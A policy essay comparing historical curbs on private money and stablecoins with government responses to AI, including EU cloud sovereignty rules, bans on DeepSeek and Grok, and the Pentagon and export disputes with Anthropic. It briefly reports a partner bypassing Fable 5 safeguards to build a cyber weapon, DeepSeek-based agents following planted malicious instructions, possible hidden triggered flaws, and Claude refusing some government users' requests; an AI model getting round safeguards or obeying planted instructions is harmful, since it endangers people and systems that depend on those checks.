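At the start of 1863 the United States had nearly 1,500 state-chartered banks, whose notes in circulation came to about $239 million that year. Congress passed the National Currency Act in February 1863, and revised it in 1864, to deal with these private notes and help the federal government borrow for the Civil War. A bank could now obtain a federal charter, buy US government bonds and deposit them with the Treasury in return for uniform notes worth up to 90 per cent of the bonds. Congress created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC)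 to supervise these national banks.

Many banks preferred to keep printing their own notes, so in March 1865 Congress passed a 10 per cent tax on state bank notes, payable from July 1866 by any bank that paid them out. A bank that lent $100 of its own notes at 7 per cent would have earned $7 in a year and owed $10 in tax. State bank notes fell from about $143 million in 1865 to $20 million in 1866 and $4 million in 1867. The number of national banks rose from 467 in 1864 to more than 1,600 in 1866, many of them former state banks.

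A bank in Maine challenged the tax, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869). The Court reasoned that Congress, having created a national currency, could restrain the circulation of other notes to protect it. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote the opinion, had promoted the national banks when he was Treasury Secretary.

The tax effectively banned state bank notes but let the banks stay in business. A bank could take a federal charter and continue issuing notes on the government's terms, or keep its state charter and fund itself with deposits. Enough banks chose deposits that state banks outnumbered national ones again by the 1890s.

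### Europe writes rules for foreign-currency tokens

The European Union followed a similar course after Libra. When its governments set conditions for global stablecoins in December 2019, they had no law that clearly applied. The European Commission proposed one in September 2020. The EU adopted it in 2023 as the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, and its stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024.

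An issuer now needs authorisation from an EU country, must hold reserves and may not pay interest. For tokens whose value tracks a basket of assets or currencies, as Libra's would have, the European Central Bank (ECB) can block authorisation on grounds that include a threat to monetary sovereignty. This made the objection that France and Germany raised in 2019 part of EU law.

The law also limits the use of foreign money for everyday payments. The issuer of a token tied to a non-EU currency must stop issuing it if payments within one currency area exceed an average of 1 million transactions and €200 million a day. The euro area has about 350 million people, so the cap would take effect if one resident in 350 spent slightly more than €200 a day in such a token. Trading the token for other crypto-assets, which is what most people now do with stablecoins, mostly does not count toward the cap.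 The cap therefore mainly restricts the use that worried regulators about Libra.

Circle obtained a French licence under these terms in July 2024. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, did not apply, and by early 2025 the big exchanges had stopped offering its token to European customers.

### Whether Libra sped up public digital money

Governments can also answer a private currency with a public one. A central bank digital currency is digital money that a central bank issues for use by the public or by banks. Wang Xin, who headed research at China's central bank, said in July 2019 that Libra had pushed the bank to step up its work on a digital currency. In the September statement rejecting Libra, the French and German finance ministers encouraged European central banks to work faster on public digital currencies. The ECB published its first full report on a digital euro in October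 2020.

Much of this work began before Libra. China's central bank began researching a digital currency in 2014 and started pilots in late 2019, according to Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026). Sweden's central bank began its project in 2017. In annual surveys by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, the share of central banks working on a digital currency was already 70 per cent in 2018, before Facebook announced Libra. It rose to 80 per cent in 2019 and 86 per cent in 2020. The later rise is hard to attribute to Libra because the pandemic moved many payments online. Libra probably brought Europe's project forward, but China would almost certainly have had a digital currency anyway.

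The digital yuan is now the largest of these currencies. By the end of September 2026, Xinhua reported, people and businesses had made 4.3 billion transactions with it, worth about 31 trillion yuan ($4.61 trillion). In September the number of transactions was 12 per cent higher than a year earlier and their value was 123 per cent higher, so the average payment had roughly doubled, to almost 19,000 yuan (about $2,800). Payments that large suggest that businesses and government bodies account for most of the value. In January 2026 China changed the currency's legal form from something close to cash to a kind of bank deposit. The central bank needed commercial banks to distribute the currency, and the change gives them more reason to do so.

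### Why the United States licensed what it had blocked

President Donald Trump signed the Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act (GENIUS Act) on 18 July 2025. Latham & Watkins' *OCC Issues Proposal to Implement the GENIUS Act* explains that the law covers tokens whose issuer promises to redeem them for a fixed amount of money. Bank subsidiaries can issue them, and so can other firms with federal or state approval. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash, short-term US government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens.

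The original Libra would not have met this definition, because its value in dollars would have moved every day. Diem's final plan, a dollar token issued by a California bank, would have come close. In 2021 the President's Working Group was willing to let insured banks issue such tokens, and Congress later let other firms issue them too.

The stablecoin market grew without Facebook, from a few billion dollars when the company announced Libra to about $250 billion when Trump signed the Act and more than $300 billion by October 2025. Like the notes of the 1860s, stablecoins were already in circulation, and a ban would have hurt millions of holders. Licensing gave regulators control over reserves, which had largely been up to the issuers.

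The government also had a financial interest in stablecoins. Tether alone reported holding about $135 billion of US government debt in September 2025. Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury Secretary, expects stablecoins to increase demand for that debt and extend the dollar's reach. He has compared the GENIUS Act with Abraham Lincoln's National Currency Act of 1863, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026). The comparison is a good one because both laws gave private issuers a federal licence and encouraged them to buy government bonds. The OCC, which the 1863 law created, also administers much of the new system. However, unlike the national bank notes of the 1860s, stablecoins have no government guarantee.

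In January 2025 Trump signed an executive order that stopped federal agencies from working on a central bank digital currency and promoted dollar stablecoins instead. Libra's defenders had argued in 2019 that a private American token could compete with a Chinese state currency, and this was now close to official policy.

Political money mattered too. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main political fund, spent more than $130 million with its affiliates on the 2024 elections, and a company linked to the Trump family launched its own stablecoin in March 2025. But support went well beyond the president's allies, with 102 Democrats voting for the Act when the House passed it by 308 votes to 122.

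Congress accepted dollar stablecoins but remained wary of companies like Facebook. A listed company whose main business is not finance can issue a stablecoin only if the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two banking regulators all agree that it poses no material risk to the financial system.

The Act and the OCC's final rule, issued on 21 October 2026, take effect on 18 January 2027. Law360's *Fed Pitches Stablecoin Issuer Rules In Latest Genius Act Push* reports that the Federal Reserve has proposed rules for the issuers it oversees. Regulators have yet to settle whether to limit the "rewards" that crypto platforms can offer customers for holding tokens, a question that bears on monetary sovereignty. The Act bans issuers from paying interest, but the OCC dropped its proposed limits on rewards, according to EconoTimes' *OCC Rule Drops Proposed Limits on Stablecoin Rewards, Drawing ABA Criticism*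 (2026). Banks objected because rewards could draw deposits away from them. Rewards would also make tokens attractive for saving, the use that the G7 Working Group had considered most dangerous in 2019.

### Why other governments see dollar stablecoins as a threat

A US licence makes dollar tokens safer to hold, and so more attractive in countries with unstable currencies. As Libra's critics had feared, if people there adopted them, central banks would lose some influence over the economy and the issuers would collect the income from issuing money. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, reserves of $300 billion would earn about $12 billion a year.

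European officials worry more about dependence. In a speech published by the BIS, a representative of the Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro area's national central banks) warned that if digital asset markets lacked a widely available way to settle in euros, "non-European solutions" could fill the gap and create new dependencies. In response, the Eurosystem planned to launch its own settlement service, Pontes.

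The digital euro is the equivalent project for the public, and it would also reduce Europe's reliance on American card companies. It won key backing in the European Parliament in June 2026, amid what BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) called "fraying transatlantic relationships". This concern had become practical by November, when talks on the digital euro law lasted more than 14 hours and ended without a deal early on the 19th, according to Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026). Negotiators could not agree on access for people whom a foreign government has sanctioned but the EU has not, such as the judges of the International Criminal Court sanctioned by the United States. American firms must follow American sanctions, and the GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order.

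Europe's alternative, the digital euro, will take years. The ECB plans a pilot in the second half of 2027 with 36 payment providers, and with staff from the ECB and national central banks as users, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). The digital euro could follow in 2029, but only if the EU adopts the law in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB enters next phase of digital euro development* (2026). Brussels had promised a deal by the end of the year, and the negotiators agreed to meet again. Dollar stablecoins still have little role in everyday European payments, so the danger lies mostly in the future. But American issuers will have a full legal framework at least two years before Europe has a digital euro.

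### Licences are commoner than bans

These cases suggest that governments usually license, tax or cap private money or offer a public substitute, often in combination, and rarely just prohibit it. Libra's product fits this pattern, since the United States licensed dollar stablecoins within four years of Diem's end, but the fate of the company behind it does not. The banks of the 1840s and 1860s survived by accepting new terms, while Diem accepted most of the terms that regulators set and still could not launch.

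Timing probably explains much of this difference. Peel and Congress faced banks with thousands of customers and political allies, and abruptly cancelling their notes would have caused a crisis. Nobody held Libra, so governments could block it with little disruption. Blocking a private currency may be easiest before launch, and licensing it may become more attractive as people come to rely on it. Only a handful of cases support this explanation, so it is a tendency at most.

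Some governments have used outright bans. In 1933 Austria's central bank stopped the town of Wörgl from issuing its own currency, which the town had used to pay for public works during the Depression. The ban was easy to enforce because it applied to one small town. China declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal in September 2021, when it had capital controls to protect and was testing the digital yuan as a public substitute.

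In April 2018 India's central bank came close to banning cryptocurrency by ordering banks to stop serving cryptocurrency businesses. The Supreme Court struck down the order in March 2020 as disproportionate, and since April 2022 the government has taxed cryptocurrency gains at 30 per cent.

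## The view that governments will shut foreign AI out

The case for expecting bans is that a dependent government can block a foreign AI developer more easily than it can license one. Licensing works only if the government can inspect the company, fine it and withdraw the licence, which it can rarely do when the developer's staff, servers and money are all abroad. It can, however, give orders to the ministries, internet providers and app stores that connect the developer to users on its own territory.

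### Why a ban is often the easiest response

A regulator needs people who can test a foreign model, cooperation from its developer and a law that sets out what the model may do in order to supervise it, but needs only a list of web addresses and an order to a few internet providers to block it. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and is still phasing it in, whereas Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, in January 2026, about two weeks after complaints began to spread about the sexualised images it produced.

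A ban also costs the government little because it does not have to buy or build anything, though the developer loses customers and people lose the service. The threat of losing a national market also gives a regulator some leverage over a company it has no other way to pressure.

Supervision might not prevent some risks even if it were possible. A Chinese developer can promise to keep its users' data private, but China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. A government that distrusts a company's home government may therefore see excluding the company as the only reliable protection.

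Exclusion can be mild or severe. A government can keep a service out of public contracts, ban it from officials' devices, press app stores to remove it, block it on the network, or forbid people to use it at all.

### Public contracts: the EU package of June 2026

The largest attempt to exclude foreign suppliers from public contracts is the technology package that the European Commission published on 3 June 2026. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), the package combines two proposed laws, one on cloud computing and AI and one on semiconductors, with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for using AI in energy.

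The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) matters for foreign AI because most customers reach frontier models through the cloud. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three non-European companies hold more than 70 per cent. The Commission wants to protect public bodies from foreign laws that could expose their data or interrupt their service.

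The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act sorts cloud services into four levels of assurance. Providers can declare for themselves that they meet level 1. For the higher levels, they must pay an independent auditor to review the service every year. Level 3 excludes providers under the control of a non-EU country unless the Commission has approved that country, and level 4 excludes them without exception. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that a level 4 provider must also show that nobody outside the EU has effective control over the design or maintenance of its software.

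The text names no company, but the United States would struggle to meet its conditions for approving a country. The country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or to apply sanctions that European law does not recognise. It must not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology, and it must open its own public contracts to European cloud firms. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said that the CLOUD Act made it "difficult for American companies to reach level 3", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. She wanted to be sure that nobody could activate a "kill switch". Washington's order to Anthropic came nine days after the package. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* says the order gave the sovereignty agenda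 "a salience that no policy communication could have manufactured".

Each member state would have a year after the law enters into force to decide which of its public activities matter to public order, in areas such as defence, policing, energy and health. It would also decide whether those activities need level 2, 3 or 4. Public bodies doing that work could then buy only services recognised at one of those levels, and would have up to 12 months to leave a service that did not meet the required level. The Commission could overrule a country that set its levels too low. Other public bodies would need only level 1.

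The effect is narrower than some headlines implied. The package would bar Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the most sensitive government contracts, according to Hajdari's Euronews report, *Public ownership of AI?*. But Virkkunen expects most public services to need only levels 1 and 2, which foreign-controlled companies can reach. Private companies could assess their own risks but would not have to, although the Commission could later impose requirements on critical sectors. Public bodies buying innovative cloud or AI systems would also have to give bidders credit for contributing to European industry. Agence Europe reports that this credit is worth 15 points out of 120, so it could decide only close contests.

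The package also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which would require growth of about 17 to 25 per cent a year. Each country would have six months to designate at least one zone in which permits take no longer than 12 months. The Commission could also give special status to projects that, for example, use European chips or serve hospitals and research. Open Future lists targets of €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for cloud, AI and very large AI computing sites, and €120 billion more for semiconductors. The Commission has not budgeted most of this money and hopes to attract it from public and private investors. In its advisory opinion *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the European Economic and Social Committee asked for the financing to be "secured rather than assumed".

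Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gave the view of an industry association whose members include Amazon and Google. *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (Daily Sabah, 2026) noted that the plans could further anger Washington. But *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion with Warso, 2026) found the law "likely to preserve the status quo". It argued that the law treats dependence as an information security problem, and that the law's "public order" test leaves much of the public sector outside the stricter levels. If Virkkunen is right that few services need levels 3 and 4, Irion and Warso's criticism is the better one.

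Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on the text before the package becomes law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. A week earlier, members of the European Parliament called for the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

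European telecoms operators welcomed the direction of Parliament's draft report but urged caution about imposing sovereignty requirements on private operators of critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. Their association, Connect Europe (2026), also warned that limiting fast permits to special zones could create a "two-speed" build-out. The Commission plans a start-up period from 2028 to 2030, so American cloud firms are unlikely to lose many contracts under the law before then.

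### Official devices and app stores: DeepSeek

Governments have moved much faster against Chinese AI. DeepSeek's chatbot, which stored its users' data in China, became one of the most downloaded apps in the world in January 2025. On 4 February Australia's Department of Home Affairs used the government's protective security rules to order federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. Taiwan had restricted official use a few days earlier, and the Czech government followed in July. Several American states also restricted it, and the US defence law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. These bans have no end date and are easy to enforce because governments control the devices. Private citizens in all these places could still use the app.

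App stores can block new users from a service by removing its app. DeepSeek disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores in late January 2025, after Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what it did with personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to stop processing Italians' data, with no end date.

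South Korea's privacy regulator took a gentler course. In February 2025 DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads of its app while the regulator checked whether the company complied with the country's personal information law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed available. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to firms abroad without the users' consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

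In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner tried to enforce the GDPR by reporting DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires large platforms to consider such reports but leaves the decision to them.

### Orders and network blocks: ChatGPT, X and Grok

Italy had already used the GDPR against an American company. On 30 March 2023 its data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI, not the regulator, cut off Italian users the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after publishing more information, giving people a way to object to the use of their data and adding an age check.

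The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared Italian software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with developers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. At the same time, searches rose for tools that get round blocks, including virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Output may therefore have recovered because the ban was easy to evade, rather than because ChatGPT mattered little.

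In August 2024 Brazil blocked X, Elon Musk's social network. X is not an AI developer, but the case shows how much force a government can use against a foreign platform. X had closed its Brazilian office that month during a dispute over court orders to suspend accounts. Brazilian law requires foreign companies to have a local representative, and the country's 2014 internet law lets courts suspend online services. On 30 August Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block the site. X had about 22 million users in Brazil, many of whom moved to Bluesky, a rival that gained more than two million accounts within days.

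The court also froze money belonging to Starlink, the satellite internet company Musk controls, to recover X's fines. In September X briefly came back for many Brazilians after it rerouted its traffic, and the court imposed further fines. X then named a representative, suspended the accounts and paid about 28.6 million reais (roughly $5 million). Moraes lifted the block on 8 October.

Three governments blocked Grok in January 2026, when people were using it to make sexualised images of women and children from real photographs. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that lets its communications ministry cut off services carrying prohibited content. Malaysia followed the next day under its communications law, complaining that the company relied too much on users to report abuse. The Philippines blocked it later that week.

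Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company restricted image editing and promised further safeguards. The blocks probably reduced casual use, but they were weak. Malaysia's interfered with the system that translates web addresses into machine addresses, so users could get around it with a VPN or by changing their settings. Regulators in Britain and the EU, which have laws on harmful online content, opened investigations instead and left the service running.

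### Forbidding use: China and American models

To make a block work, a government has to deal with the people who evade it. Brazil's court threatened anyone who used a VPN to reach X with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,900) a day. China has gone furthest, with rules dating from the 1990s that forbid people to use unofficial channels for international internet connections and allow fines of up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,200).

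China's generative AI rules of August 2023 require chatbots that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register. If a foreign service does not comply, the internet regulator can have it blocked. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services, and none was a leading American chatbot. Apple turned to Alibaba for a model when it wanted to offer AI features on iPhones in China.

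American companies also keep their models out of China. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT there, and it began blocking Chinese access to its API in July 2024. In 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. Even so, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models for training. If developers can get around an exclusion that both governments and the companies support, an ordinary ban will not keep out a determined user.

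### The American debate over Chinese open-weight models

A web block can't keep out an open-weight model, because anyone can download a copy. Days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular, Microsoft and Amazon were offering DeepSeek's model on their own clouds, where customers' data did not go to China. Many American companies now build on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's models for customer service.

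The question of whether to restrict Chinese AI models became more pressing in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. British and American evaluators tested it that month and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Supporters of restrictions can cite this result and the possibility of hidden flaws that activate only under certain conditions. In September 2025, the American evaluators found that software agents built on DeepSeek's model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. There is also an economic argument for restrictions, since cheap Chinese models that learned partly from American ones take business away from the companies that paid for the research.

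Opponents reply that a ban would come too late to remove copies already in circulation, and that hackers would ignore it. It would hurt start-ups and universities, which use the models because they are cheap and easy to modify. A company that runs a model on its own machines does not send data to China, so the main reason for the bans on DeepSeek's app does not apply.

Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, considered the related question of whether Washington should limit foreigners' access to American models. He argued that restrictions push customers to other suppliers, with whom they tend to stay, and that the United States should spread its models as widely as possible, except where military uses or hostile governments were involved. He also cited reports that Beijing was considering tighter limits on exports of its best models, which would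 cut American users off from future Chinese models without any action by Congress.

In the United States, a bill introduced in June 2025 would keep AI made by China and other adversaries out of federal agencies, while Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill would ban all imports of Chinese AI technology. The restrictions that Congress had passed by the end of 2025 covered the Pentagon and its contractors but not private use. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that open-weight models are "more politically exposed" than people assume.

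### Which bans last

Malaysia's block on Grok lasted 12 days and Indonesia's 22. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for 28 days, X in Brazil for 39, and new downloads of DeepSeek in South Korea for 72. Each ban ended after the company had changed something or promised to. The bans were an effective way to make a foreign company answer a regulator, which then had little reason to continue them.

The bans that have lasted rest on distrust of a foreign government. DeepSeek can change its privacy policy but remains subject to Chinese law, so Australia has had no obvious reason to allow the app back on government devices. The EU's proposal would treat American cloud firms similarly at its highest levels, where a provider's good conduct would not make up for foreign control. Lasting exclusion is therefore most likely in defence and other sensitive government work, and for services from rival countries.

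Shutting out foreign AI also depends on having a substitute. Australia could ban DeepSeek with almost no disruption because its officials had American models to use instead, and China could block American chatbots while its own companies built competitors. A country without a good alternative would cut off its own access to capable AI, which is what it fears a foreign government might do.

No government with an open internet is known to have given up frontier AI altogether. North Korea comes closest, but it has kept almost all its citizens off the global internet since long before chatbots existed. Even the EU's proposal would let a public body buy a cloud service without the required recognition if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would cost disproportionately more.

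## The view that home governments will control AI firms without owning them

Most governments can only keep a foreign model out of their own countries, but the developer's home government can decide whether anyone gets it at all. On this view, home governments will settle for that control without buying the firms, because existing law already gives them most of the power that ownership would. They license exports, they are large customers, and emergency laws let them direct private industry. In June 2026, a single letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models worldwide, without the government needing a stake in the company.

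### Why a government may not need to own an AI firm

A frontier developer cannot easily move out of its home government's reach. Its engineers and data centres are mostly in one country, and the people who run it can go to prison there. Under US export law, a deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Control also costs governments far less than ownership. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies will spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. A government that owned the industry would have to fund that investment and bear any losses, whereas under regulation shareholders do so. Regulators can also act within hours, while nationalization usually requires legislation and compensation.

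The main weakness of this view is that governments can stop a firm more easily than they can direct it. Officials can refuse a licence or cancel a contract without the firm's help, but they need its engineers to get a different model. So far American officials have stopped Anthropic from selling its models but have not made it drop restrictions it wanted to keep.

### The rule on model weights, 2025

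The US government first tried to control AI models with an ordinary published regulation. In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. It also required a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models.

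Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This left the department without a published threshold or licence category for advanced models, so officials had neither to apply when they decided a year later that a particular model was dangerous.

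### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had not treated these limits as a security risk and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

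In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

The department argued that the military answers to the law and to elected leaders, so a supplier should have no veto over its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander in combat might not be able to wait for an answer.

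Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so limiting the department to lawful uses would not protect Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

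Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to lose. Hegseth never invoked the act, so nobody knows whether it could force a company to remove limits from an AI model.

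Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

Accounts give different dates for the designation because it took several days. Hegseth announced it on 27 February, made it formal by signing the determination on 3 March, and notified Anthropic by a letter that arrived on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here".

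Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers tied to the department, and several billion dollars in 2026. The department's own contracts were worth much less. As with the senators' letter to Visa in 2019, most of the pressure came from the threat to the rest of the company's business.

### Two courts and two laws

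Hegseth had relied on two laws that are challenged in different courts, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case covered the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what the military typed into it. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, but argued that it could not trust the company.

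Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Claude's exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in which Congress referred to "any person" and not to an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over its use in an overseas operation had also left the Department of War unsure whether it would work when needed.

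Lin had given similar evidence little weight. The refusals she examined, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve them. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

The appeals judges disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's motive mattered. The majority thought only its actions did. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that on the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a security risk by openly enforcing a contract term that the department considers unreasonable. The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

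The dispute is still in the courts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against an earlier injunction by Lin is on hold until the outcome. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott.

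The Pentagon has shown that it can seriously harm a company that refuses its terms. It has not obtained an unrestricted version of Claude, but it did not strictly need one, because OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on the day of its break with Anthropic. A government with only one capable developer would have more reason to compel that developer.

### The executive order and the export order, June 2026

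The government remained interested in Anthropic's work despite the Pentagon dispute. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic shared it only with selected organisations for defensive use. The National Security Agency and NASA began using it while the administration was still fighting the company in court.

Mythos also changed the administration's approach to new models. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers could give federal agencies access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before its release. Agencies would design a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA would decide which models the framework covered. Trump said he did not intend to create a mandatory licence. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but generally cannot impose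 new duties on private companies unless a law authorises it. The administration could impose export controls because Congress had already delegated that power.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with added safeguards for public use. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, the law firm HSF Kramer reported.

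Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Regulators normally publish a list of controlled goods and technologies, and companies check their products against it. The requirement in an is-informed letter binds the company as soon as it receives the letter, and the department does not have to publish the letter or invite comments.

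The department had mostly used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China. Nvidia said in April 2025 that a licence requirement of this kind, on its H20 chip, could cost it up to $5.5 billion. No such letter had restricted access to an AI model or covered every foreign national.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no way to tell who was American. A customer's email address and payment card do not reveal citizenship. An internet address can suggest that a customer is in the United States, but the order covered foreigners there as well as abroad. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than risk prosecution.

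The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was unusual for an export rule to stop some of a product's makers from using it. The order did not cover US citizens or permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate the effect when they claim that such a rule would shut most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, on the grounds that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff are foreign-born.

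On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

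### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, the government said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass the model's safeguards so that it could produce a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that regulators already knew about it and that competing models had it too.

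The government had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. If the safeguards on Fable 5 could fail, anyone with an account might have gained much of the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos in April. Withdrawing the model would not undo the damage once attackers had exploited a flaw in a power grid or a bank, and waiting for a full review could have given them days or weeks to use the model.

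Anthropic's answer was strong if its account of the facts was accurate. Restricting one company's models does little for security if competitors keep selling models with the same weakness. Anthropic had also given the government a preview of the model before release and worked with it on the risks.

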